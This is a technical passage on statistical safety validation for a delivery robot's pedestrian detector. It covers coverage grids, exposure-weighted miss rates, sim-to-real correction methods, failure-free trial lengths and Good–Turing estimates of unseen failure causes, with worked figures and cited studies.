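The delivery company Nuro uses a list of conflict types that predates its vehicles. Yildiz and colleagues, from Stanford and Nuro, took 95 types from a large American study of human drivers, including leaving the road and turning across another vehicle's path. People labelled a few recorded scenes by conflict type, and a large vision-language model trained on these labels produced many more. SCOUT, a small model that needs little compute, then learned to predict the labels from features that the vehicle's perception system had already computed.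 *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, March 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage.

An outside list has the advantage of being harder to adjust to suit the test set. Labelling scenes from the perception system's own features takes little effort, but it could mislabel scenes where perception failed. If the system misses a person, its features may contain little trace of that person. For the delivery robot, labels should come from the staged set-up, the simulator or a human.

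At Bosch, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, proposed a method in 2025 that connects coverage to performance. It compares the share of each subgroup in the data, such as pedestrians in rain, with its share in the intended ODD. A part of the ODD passes if

P(s ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is the model's performance there, τ is the target and 1 − α is the required confidence. If a part does not pass, the method distinguishes a data gap, where there is too little evidence to judge, from a confirmed performance gap. In the robot's fidelity checks, the predictor flagged nine of nine real misses beside glass and 41 of 60 in rain. With a target of 85%, glass is a data gap and needs more examples, while rain is a performance gap and needs a better predictor. A plain count of examples would have shown only that glass had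 fewer.

ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), describes how to turn scenarios into test cases for highly automated vehicles. It requires scenarios to be realisable and includes a comparison of each test as specified with the test as carried out. Its clause on coverage is based on executed tests and contains recommendations, whereas most neighbouring clauses contain requirements. A developer can apply the same comparison to generated images by counting each one under the conditions it actually shows. An image made from the prompt "pedestrian in heavy rain" should not count towards heavy rain if it shows only drizzle.

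### How a high number can mislead

A coarse bin can count as covered even when the set misses the part of the range that matters most. With the sun 5 degrees above the horizon, its reflection on wet paving lies about 5.7 metres ahead of the robot's camera. At 15 degrees, it lies 1.9 metres ahead, close to the robot's stopping distance of 1.3 metres. If every low-sun image in the set has the sun at 5 degrees, the cell is filled, but no image shows the glare near the stopping distance, where the robot most needs to see.

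The number of examples per cell matters just as much. With one image in each cell, 720 images give 100% coverage of the grid. But if the predictor flags only 80% of the misses in some cell, it has a four in five chance of flagging the single example, and the cell would then count as both covered and passed. Requiring ten misses per cell makes such a weakness easier to notice, but requires 7,200 manufactured failures.

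Impossible combinations can make the score too low or too high. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 36 combinations, of which only 34 are valid. The effect would be much larger for the robot if its grid had separate attributes for rain and wet pavement. The grid would then have 1,080 cells, 360 of them for rain on dry pavement. A developer who tested all 720 valid cells would score only 67%. But a simulator can render rain on dry pavement, so another developer could test the 360 impossible cells and only half of the valid ones, and also report 67%.

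Developers can also raise coverage by shortening the list. Suppose the robot's set covers 456 of the 720 cells, or 63%, and includes no reflective backgrounds. Removing reflective backgrounds from the list leaves 480 cells, so coverage rises to 95% with no new tests, even though the robot still passes reflective bus shelters every day. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for the list as it stood before testing began, with a reason for every later removal.

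A low coverage score is much easier to interpret than a high one. If 264 cells have no tests, the developer knows where evidence is missing. Even a perfect score doesn't account for failure types missing from the list, and it gives a cell the robot encounters every day the same weight as one it encounters once a year. Once the images have labels, a short script can find the untested cells without running the detector.

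The list of empty cells is therefore more useful in a safety case than the percentage. Of the 264 empty cells, 240 have a reflective background, so most of the shortfall has a single cause, and the developer could start to fix it by recording a few volunteers at a glass bus shelter. The other 24 need individual attention.

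## Turning test results into an operating failure rate

Even if the developer fills all the empty cells, the number of misses in the set depends only on how many the developer chose to make. To get a rate per hour of operation, the developer also needs to know how often the robot meets each condition and how often the detector misses a person in that condition.

### Weighting by exposure

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain the problem for automated vehicles. They want to know the probability of failure in a scenario picked at random with the frequencies of real operation. If the developer divides the ODD into n groups of conditions, this probability is

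θ = θ₁ × Op₁ + θ₂ × Op₂ + … + θₙ × Opₙ,

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in group i and Opᵢ is the group's exposure, as a share of all scenarios. Coverage does not appear in the formula, so a set can reach 100% coverage and leave θ unknown.

Faults in ordinary software differ widely in how often they cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year" faults, meaning that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation on one system. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years prevents ten. A fleet of 1,000 systems would run into a given 5,000-year fault about every five years.

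A generator that searches for images the detector gets wrong can lead a developer to make the same mistake, by producing hundreds of misses under conditions the fleet will rarely meet.

### The case for testing rare conditions anyway

Testing only what the robot usually meets also has a drawback. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with a simple model in which the system has one fault and the developer fixes it completely once a test reveals it. If the fault causes a failure in a share q of operating encounters, the expected failure probability after testing on t random encounters is q × (1 − q)ᵗ. If the developer allocates the tests by condition instead, the chance that none of those tests reveals the fault replaces the factor (1 − q)ᵗ.

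Suppose 80% of the delivery robot's encounters with people happen in clear conditions, 17% in degraded ones and 3% in severe ones. Suppose also that in just one of these groups, a fault makes the detector fail in 1 of 500 encounters, and that the developer can run about 1,000 tests.

| Where the fault appears | Chance of finding it with 1,000 random encounters | Chance with 333 tests in each group |
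|---|---|---|
| Severe conditions | 6% | 49% |
| Clear conditions | 80% | 49% |

Equal allocation is better for a group whose exposure is well below its share of the tests, and worse for one whose exposure is well above that share. The fault in clear conditions would cause about 27 times as many failures in operation as the fault in severe conditions, so a developer who tests only severe conditions could overlook it.

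Deliberate testing is also the only practical way to measure the failure rate in severe conditions. At two encounters an hour, the robot meets a person in severe conditions about once every 17 hours, so 1,000 such encounters would take almost 17,000 hours of operation. A team can use volunteers and a hose to stage them much faster.

The developer can correct for this imbalance with importance sampling. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) gives this method as the standard example of weighted sampling. The developer multiplies each result by the weight p(x) / p′(x), where p(x) is the probability of condition x in operation and p′(x) is its probability in the test. If severe conditions make up 3% of operation but half of all tests, each result from a severe condition has a weight of 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06.

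A set of manufactured failures usually lacks the data this calculation needs. It contains the misses but often omits the attempts in which the detector found the person, and p′ may be unknown if a search algorithm was used to find the failures. The developer should therefore record every attempt and how the generator selected it. A set without those records can still test the predictor, but it can't provide the detector's miss rate.

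### Splitting the rate into a trigger and a response

ISO 21448 includes a two-term version of the sum in an annex. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, write it as

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × probability of the behaviour given the trigger.

In the annex's example, a vehicle collides with an object because it detects the object late or not at all. This can happen only when an object is present, so the developer can count objects in ordinary driving data and measure detection in separate tests. The developer can then choose the cheapest method for each measurement.

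Each estimate is also uncertain. Suppose the robot's logs show, with 97.5% confidence, that it meets people in severe conditions at most 0.08 times an hour, and tests show, with the same confidence, that at most 6 × 10⁻⁵ of these encounters end in an unflagged miss. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ unflagged misses per hour in severe conditions, with at least 95% confidence. This result can be too low only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5%. In general, two bounds with error probabilities α₁ and α₂ give a combined confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂), whether or not their errors are independent.

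Under this rule, the confidence guaranteed for the total falls as terms are added. With three groups of conditions and three terms in each, nine bounds at 95% confidence guarantee only 55% for the total. To guarantee 95%, each bound needs about 99.4% confidence, which means looser bounds or longer tests. It is therefore better to use a few broad groups to calculate the rate and keep the 720 cells for finding gaps.

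The probabilities must also apply to the system under test. Betschinske and colleagues point out that there is no established method for adjusting a value measured on an earlier system. After a detector update, the developer can usually keep the rain statistics but has to measure the miss rates again. Even the trigger rate may change if the new software chooses different routes.

The same annexes similarly calculate the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that the behaviour leads to harm. If reviewers tolerate one injury in a million hours and one unflagged miss in ten injures someone, the robot's acceptance criterion is a limit of 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ unflagged misses per hour. The one-in-ten figure then needs evidence as well.

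### The delivery robot's sum

The developer sorts the grid's cells into three groups by how often the detector misses people in them, and weights the cells within each group by exposure. At two encounters an hour, the hourly rate of unflagged misses in each row of the table is 2 × exposure × miss rate × share of misses not flagged.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Detector's miss rate | Misses flagged | Unflagged misses per hour |
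|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 80% | 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Degraded | 17% | 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Severe | 3% | 10⁻³ | 95% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 100% | | | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The criterion is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which leaves 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for everything not on the list. The developer has to support that part with separate evidence.

Severe conditions make up 3% of encounters but cause 43% of the unflagged misses, so the total depends heavily on the 95% flag rate in that row. If this figure comes from manufactured failures and the predictor flags only 80% of real misses in severe conditions, the row rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the total to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the robot fails to meet the criterion.

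A much smaller drop would also be enough. At 90%, the listed conditions alone use up almost all of the criterion, and at 85% the total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The tolerance of ten percentage points in the earlier fidelity check is too generous for this row, because it would accept a predictor that flags 85% of real misses. The developer should set each tolerance by working backwards from the sum.

The clear row contributes little only if its miss rate is as low as 2 × 10⁻⁶. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million clear encounters without a miss. If the developer can show only that the rate is below 10⁻⁵, which takes about 300,000 such encounters, the row rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the total to 9.6 × 10⁻⁶, leaving almost no allowance for unlisted failures.

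The detector's overall miss rate should be combined with the predictor's average flagged share weighted by misses, which is 93%. Weighting by encounters gives 82%, mostly because the share is 80% in clear conditions, where few misses occur. Using 82% would give 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ unflagged misses per hour, and the robot would wrongly fail. Calculating each row separately avoids this mistake.

### CUBICS: keeping the evidence separate for each situation

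*CUBICS*, a method from August 2026, builds this kind of table from field data and records how much evidence supports each row. It divides the ODD into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain, low wind and daytime. It assumes that a component's failure rate is roughly constant within a situation, and updates only the situations in which a new result may have occurred.

For each situation, the method turns the counts into an "opinion" in subjective logic, a system for calculating with probabilities that states uncertainty separately. If the detector found r people and missed s, the opinion has three parts that add up to 1:

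- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected share of people found is belief + *a* × uncertainty. The base rate, *a*, is a prior guess that the method sets to 0.5 by default. With no data, the uncertainty is 1, so the expected share equals the guess. The guess matters less as results accumulate.

The vehicle may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's. The method then combines the situations' opinions into a total, weighting each by how often its situation is believed to occur. The total includes uncertainty from both the situations with little data and the estimated frequencies.

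CUBICS first checked its method on 5,000 simulated cycles with eight situations and known failure rates, and the method recovered those rates. It then trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a large set of road images labelled by weather and time of day. The results for people were as follows.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
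| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure did not show the severe drop in fog at dawn and dusk, or that the evidence for those conditions came from only 22 people. The counts include every labelled person in single images, some of them distant or mostly hidden, so these shares are not comparable with the robot's miss rates.

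The weighted total had the same expected value as the pooled figure, 0.653, because the weights came from the same images as the results, but its uncertainty was about 21 times as large. Weighting becomes useful for a safety case when the developer replaces those weights with the robot's own exposure. For a fleet with half its encounters on clear days and half in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected share would be 0.45.

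The prior guess, or base rate, hardly mattered when there was plenty of data. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the clear daytime result from 0.6499 to 0.6503, but it moved the foggy result from 0.217 to 0.283. The only observation of a truck on a foggy night was a miss. A plain average would put the share of trucks found in those conditions at zero, whereas CUBICS gave 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67.

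The default prior has a much larger effect at the failure rates a robot needs. Suppose the delivery robot completes 1,000 encounters in severe conditions without an unflagged miss. The default formula gives an expected rate of 1 / 1,002, or about 10⁻³, which is 20 times the 5 × 10⁻⁵ that the robot's table implies. This estimate errs on the safe side, but it mostly reflects the prior. To reach the table's value, the developer would have to justify a different prior or collect about 20,000 encounters without an unflagged miss.

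Misjudged context is more dangerous because it can make a bad situation look good. The team moved up to half of the clear daytime results into situations with worse weather and found that moving even small amounts visibly raised the foggy estimate. By the counts in the table, moving just 1% of the clear daytime results, about 42 people, into the foggy situation would raise its expected share from 0.25 to about 0.51. By the method's formula, it would also lower the foggy situation's uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would look better supported. This counts against the team's conclusion that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not lead to overconfidence.

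CUBICS has other limits that matter for the robot. It gives a nearby pedestrian and a distant one the same weight, does not discount old results after the detector's performance drifts, and assumes the list of situations is complete. With many attributes, most situations would have too few results to outweigh the prior.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

Simulation can supply the large numbers that street trials cannot, but the simulated miss rate may be wrong. A developer can measure the error with pairs, each consisting of a real run and a simulated copy of it. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many predictions, then gives

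corrected mean = mean of many simulated runs + mean of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose the detector misses the volunteer in 14 of 200 real approaches (7%) and in 10 of their 200 rendered copies (5%). In 10,000 other rendered approaches, drawn from the same mix of conditions, it misses 6%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (7% − 5%) = 8%. This is higher than the real 7% because the detector missed fewer of the rendered copies than of the other rendered approaches, which suggests that the 200 staged approaches were slightly easier than usual.

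Using the simulator makes the estimate more precise only if the pairs agree well enough. With real runs alone, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. It falls to 1.0 if all ten rendered misses match real ones, but rises to 2.1 if only three do.

The control variate method reduces this risk by multiplying the simulated results by a factor β, which shrinks towards zero when they do not predict the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n pairs, k further simulated runs and the best β, the variance of the estimate is

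(1 / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)) × variance of the real results,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the example with three matching misses, ρ is about 0.2, and the variance falls by only about 4%.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picked up and placed objects, combining 60 paired trials with hundreds or thousands of additional simulated ones. Its results and those of Luo and colleagues show that the benefit of adding simulated trials depends strongly on the correlation between simulated and real outcomes.

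| Task | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle | 0.995 | Variance 82.9% lower |
| Robot arm, controller trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general controller | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Four-legged robot, error in following a set speed | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| Robot arm, general controller, easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

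In the car study, 138 pairs and 781 further simulated runs gave as precise an estimate as 807 real runs would have. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used some of the pairs to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because training used up some of the pairs.

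More simulation cannot make up for too few pairs. Badithela and colleagues reused their simulated objects to reach 50,000 runs, but the interval from their main method stopped narrowing within the first 5,000. The remaining uncertainty came from the correction, which depends on the real trials. They also found that intervals from control variates can contain the true mean less often than their stated confidence level, because the method estimates its own variance from a small sample. A reviewer should ask whether an interval's guarantee holds for the actual number of real runs or only for very large samples.

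Work in 2026 has relaxed some of the requirements. *X4Val* (2026) describes a method that learns from unpaired data, including data from other domains, but the samples in its final estimate must still come from deployment conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) still uses paired data and builds the simulated copies with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, present an algorithm that doesn't need pairs. For every possible value of the true mean, it starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against that value before each real test. It uses a bank of simulators to choose the bets, but only real results to settle them. It excludes a value when the stake against it reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. A poor simulator widens the interval, but the guarantee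 still holds, even if the tester checks after every run and stops at will. The intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those from the comparison methods, but only about 10% narrower with ten or fewer real tests.

All these methods estimate averages, and none can measure a rate of one in a million from a few hundred real runs. If the real sample contains no unflagged misses, it gives almost no information about how to correct the simulated rate. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem with checking a simulator by its overall failure rate. In their example, 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones are enough to show that the simulator does not meet their tolerance. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, both samples would probably contain no failures, so a bad simulator could pass.

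For the delivery robot, the methods are most useful for the more common quantities in the sum, such as the miss rate in staged approaches with low sun on wet paving. The developer should apply the correction within one group of conditions at a time, using real and simulated runs from the same mix, and then weight the result by exposure. Luo and colleagues warn that teams often collect the "interesting" scenarios, which breaks the assumption that the sample represents operation.

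### Errors that distort the rate

Developers often guess exposure because nobody has measured it. If severe conditions make up 6% of the robot's encounters instead of 3%, with correspondingly fewer encounters in clear conditions, the total rises from 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and reaches the criterion's limit. Weather records and the sun's position along each route are better sources than an engineer's impression, but they give shares of time, and the sum uses shares of encounters. If heavy rain falls in 5% of operating hours and half as many people are out then, it accounts for about 2.6% of encounters. Exposure also changes with new routes and roadworks, so the developer should calculate the sum using an upper bound on exposure to each of the worse conditions, and repeat it when the routes change.

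Counting repeated frames as independent trials can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose the robot completes 50 approaches to a volunteer without a miss, and the camera records 60 frames in each. If the developer treats the 3,000 frames as independent trials, they appear to show a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the frames of one approach share the same person, light and lens, so the developer has only 50 trials, which support a rate below 5.8% at the same confidence. If many approaches took place on the same afternoon, the developer should calculate the uncertainty from the variation between days.

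A milder form of this error can occur within single images. The CUBICS test included 24,650 labelled people in about 10,000 validation images, so many of them shared an image, with the same fog or glare. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than a calculation from the counts alone would give.

Misclassified conditions distort the calculated total most when exposure and miss rates come from different sources. Suppose the developer measures miss rates in staged tests but takes exposure from a weather service, which does not record mud on the lens. If half of the severe encounters are then counted as clear, the total is 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 7.0 × 10⁻⁶. If both figures came from the same labelled field data, the same mistake would not change the total, because each miss would still be counted once, though under the wrong condition.

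The developer should therefore define conditions the same way in tests and field logs, and avoid labels that depend on the camera under test. The developer can calculate the sun's position from the time and the robot's location, measure rain with a gauge on the robot, and inspect the lens after each trip.

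## Estimating the risk from failures nobody made

The robot's sum leaves an allowance of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ unflagged misses per hour for failure types not on the list. Tests on the manufactured set cannot show that these types stay within that allowance, because the set contains none of them. The developer needs other evidence, such as hours of operation or a log of minor failures, and must justify the assumption that connects this evidence to the unlisted types.

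### Hours without a failure

The most direct evidence is a long period of operation without an unflagged miss. If unflagged misses occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The developer wants a robot at or above the limit to have at most a small probability α of getting through the trial by luck. Setting e^(−λT) = α gives

T = −ln(α) / λ.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. Showing that the robot meets its full criterion of 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore takes about 300,000 hours without an unflagged miss. Showing that it meets the allowance of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about one million hours without an unflagged miss from an unlisted cause. A fleet of 50 robots, each operating 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 300,000 hours in two years and one million in almost seven.

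Robots that are safer than the limit often fail such a trial. A robot whose true miss rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of finishing without a miss, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. The developer can allow one miss, but meeting the full criterion then takes about 474,000 hours. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the developer has to decide this in advance, because extending a trial after a bad result gives a poor system another chance to pass.

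The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed a miss. The robot's log will look normal if the detector misses a person, the predictor doesn't flag the miss, and the person steps aside. The trial therefore needs a human observer or a separate sensor to find such events. It must also use the same routes, seasons and software version as real operation, so the count normally restarts when the detector is replaced.

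### Ten ways to shorten the trial

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving. Two are already part of the robot's risk calculation: working back from harm to hazardous behaviour, and splitting hazardous behaviour into a trigger and a response. The other eight are as follows.

| Approach | How it could save hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant channels | Each channel has to meet only a looser limit | The channels may share a cause of failure |
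| Lower confidence | At 67%, the robot's full criterion needs about 111,000 hours | A robot exactly at the limit passes one time in three |
| Sequential testing | The tester can decide after each result | It seldom lowers the minimum number of hours |
| Bayesian statistics | Knowledge of earlier systems counts as evidence | No standard method exists for turning that knowledge into numbers |
| Demanding routes | The vehicle meets difficult conditions more often | Nobody has shown how to correct the result for road trials |
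| Extreme value analysis | Near misses indicate how often collisions would occur | The answer depends on how the analyst measures a near miss |
| Replaying old recordings | Drives with earlier vehicles count again | No validated method converts recordings for new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Chosen scenarios replace driving | No agreed threshold exists for sufficient coverage |

They concluded that several of the ten have potential but that none can fully replace field operation.

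Extreme value analysis is attractive for unlisted failures because it needs no list of causes. The developer would record the smallest gap between the robot and a person on each approach, fit a statistical distribution to the smallest of these gaps, and use it to calculate how often the gap would reach zero. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies of ordinary driving in which this method gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than an event-free trial. However, the method extrapolates from near misses to collisions, so it is valid only if both arise in the same way. A robot that keeps half a metre from everyone it detects may have no near misses before it hits a person it failed to detect.

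### Estimating unseen types from a failure log

A failure log shows how often new causes still turn up, which a count of hours does not. The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number:

missing mass ≈ (causes seen exactly once) / (failures in the log).

McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. German operators chose three-letter sequences from a book and often picked the same ones, such as the entry at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had appeared before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

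The formula works by treating each logged failure as if it were the next one. If the robot's log contains 500 failures of any severity, and 12 of their causes appear only once, then those 12 failures are the only ones whose cause would have been new to a developer who had seen the other 499. The next failure therefore has about a 12 / 500 = 2.4% chance of having a new cause.

The robot's detector misses 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ people per hour. If 2.4% of these misses have unseen causes and the predictor flags none of them, unseen causes produce 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ unflagged misses per hour. This is within the allowance, which allows a missing mass of up to 3.1%. The developer also has to add the 12 causes to the list and test them, because a cause that is logged but then ignored still belongs to the unlisted remainder.

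The result depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the causes. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with recordings from wearable motion sensors. They estimated how much of the total probability lay in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. This share rose as they refined 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity. When they divided the data more finely still, states with fewer than five examples held about 95% of the probability. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis and took this as a sign that the method works across fields, but the match may mostly reflect how finely they divided small samples. They also used each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen states a probability of zero. The figures therefore describe states with few examples and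 don't estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of unseen states.

The delivery robot's developer could change the estimate just as easily by dividing causes more or less finely. Splitting low sun into one-degree steps might raise the number of once-only causes from 12 to 60, and the missing mass to 12%. Merging everything into "poor visibility" could reduce the missing mass to zero. A sensible rule is that two failures have the same cause if a test made for one would also have exposed the other. The developer should write the rule down before anyone classifies the failures in the log.

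Some failures have several causes, such as a wet lens and a half-hidden child. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) extends the Good-Turing method to samples that show several features at once. Its confidence interval depends only on the total number of features seen, the number seen once, and the number seen twice.

### Waiting until every type has appeared

Another approach is to estimate how much data a developer needs before every type has probably appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets until they have every coupon in a set. Hauer and colleagues applied it to driving scenarios in 2019. Their method adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to the known ones, then simulates random draws until every category has appeared. It repeats this many times and reports the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs.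 With 95% confidence, a data set of that size should contain every category at least as frequent as the imaginary one.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the HighD recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted the scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table compares the number of scenarios needed for each set of categories with the numbers for two artificial data sets from Hauer and colleagues.

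| Known categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (artificial) | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 45 (artificial) | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues found that the number of categories affects the result, contrary to what Hauer and colleagues had suggested. In the first column, 128 categories needed almost eight times as many scenarios as 64. The frequency of the rarest known category probably explains this better than the number of categories. The training data held 9,841 scenarios, so a category that appeared once had a frequency of about 1 in 10,000 and would need about 30,000 draws by itself. The figures are approximate because the team ran 100,000 simulations per setting, although its own formula required trillions.

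By the same reasoning, a log of 500 failures has at least a 95% chance of containing any particular cause that accounts for at least 0.6% of the robot's failures. This does not limit the combined share of failures from rarer causes. If forty causes each accounted for 0.1% of failures, about 24 of them would still be unseen after 500 failures, giving a missing mass of 2.4%. About 12 others would have appeared exactly once, as in the robot's log. The allowance limits the combined share, so the Good–Turing estimate suits it better.

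### How far off the estimate could be

McAllester and Schapire proved an upper bound on the missing mass that holds for any distribution of causes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ Good–Turing estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / m),

where m is the number of failures in the log. For m = 500 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.41, so the missing mass could be as high as 44%. That would mean 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ unflagged misses per hour, about 14 times the allowance and four times the full criterion.

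*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a tighter limit on how far the missing mass can exceed its average. Combining this limit with two steps from McAllester and Schapire's proof lowers the robot's bound to 23%, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. To bring the bound within the allowance, the developer would need a log of about 23,000 failures in which every cause appeared at least twice.

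These bounds are so wide partly because they must hold for every possible distribution. A rougher method treats the number of once-only causes as a random count with a Poisson distribution. With 12 observed, the developer can be about 95% confident that the expected number is at most 19.4, which corresponds to a missing mass of 3.9% and 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ unflagged misses per hour. This rate is still above the allowance, but the log would have met it with eight once-only causes instead of 12.

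More data help, but estimating the missing mass still requires an assumption about how failures are distributed. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every distribution. For example, if one cause accounts for all but one in 250,000 failures, a log of 500 failures will almost certainly contain only that cause. The same is true if it accounts for all but one in 25 million, although the missing mass is then 100 times smaller.

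The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in this sense when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many rare causes together account for a substantial share of failures. It does not become accurate when frequencies fall off quickly, such as when each cause is half as common as the one before. This is somewhat reassuring, because the developer most needs a reliable estimate when there are many rare causes.

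### Minor failures and dangerous ones

The robot's log contains failures of any severity because dangerous ones are too rare to collect in sufficient numbers. At 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, collecting 500 misses that left no room to stop would take more than five million hours. Most entries will be brief, such as a person who disappears from the detector's output for a few frames. Using the log to estimate the risk means assuming that new causes are as common among dangerous misses as among minor ones.

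The assumption is plausible when a dangerous miss is a longer version of a minor one. Glare that hides a person for three frames can hide the same person for thirty if the robot drives straight towards the sun. The assumption is less plausible for a person in an unusual costume, whom the detector may never recognise from any angle. Motion blur and sensor noise could also fill the log with brief misses, which would lower the estimate without affecting the dangerous misses.

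The developer can use the log to test the assumption. Suppose 40 of the 500 misses lasted longer than a second, and four of these had causes that appeared only once among the 40. The estimate for long misses is then 10%, or 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than three times the allowance. Small samples tend to contain a larger share of causes that appear only once, so the developer should compare this estimate with estimates from random groups of 40 shorter misses. If those estimates are also about 10%, there is no sign in the log that the causes differ. If they are 3%, the developer should not use the 2.4% figure for dangerous misses.

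### The heavy-tail argument

Developers usually fix a newly discovered failure and continue testing. Philip Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, explains why this may achieve very little. He imagines a developer who tests a self-driving car for a billion miles, during which it meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

| Kinds of surprise | Frequency of each kind | Kinds seen in a billion miles | After fixing those seen |
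|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 100 million miles | All, about 10 times each | With luck, no surprises remain |
| 100,000 | Once in 100 billion miles | 1% | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

The car starts with the same failure rate in both cases, but in the second, the developer fixes about a thousand problems and the rate falls by only 1%. More simulation doesn't solve this because, as Koopman puts it, simulation "only tests things you have thought of". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to SOTIF. With a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards is good.

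Koopman's slide has a question mark after the term. The failure log helps show whether a particular robot has such a tail. In the first case, almost no kind of surprise would appear exactly once in the billion miles, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero. In the second, about 99% of the surprises would be the only one of their kind. The robot's 2.4% is much closer to the first case, provided that minor and dangerous failures share causes.

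Another reply is that one fix can remove many surprises. The detector does not need training on every costume if training on some also helps with the rest. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an early statement of his argument, Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. His team also found a failure of this kind in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Yellow coats are common on a wet day, so this surprise was rare only in the training data, and a developer could find and fix it fairly easily.

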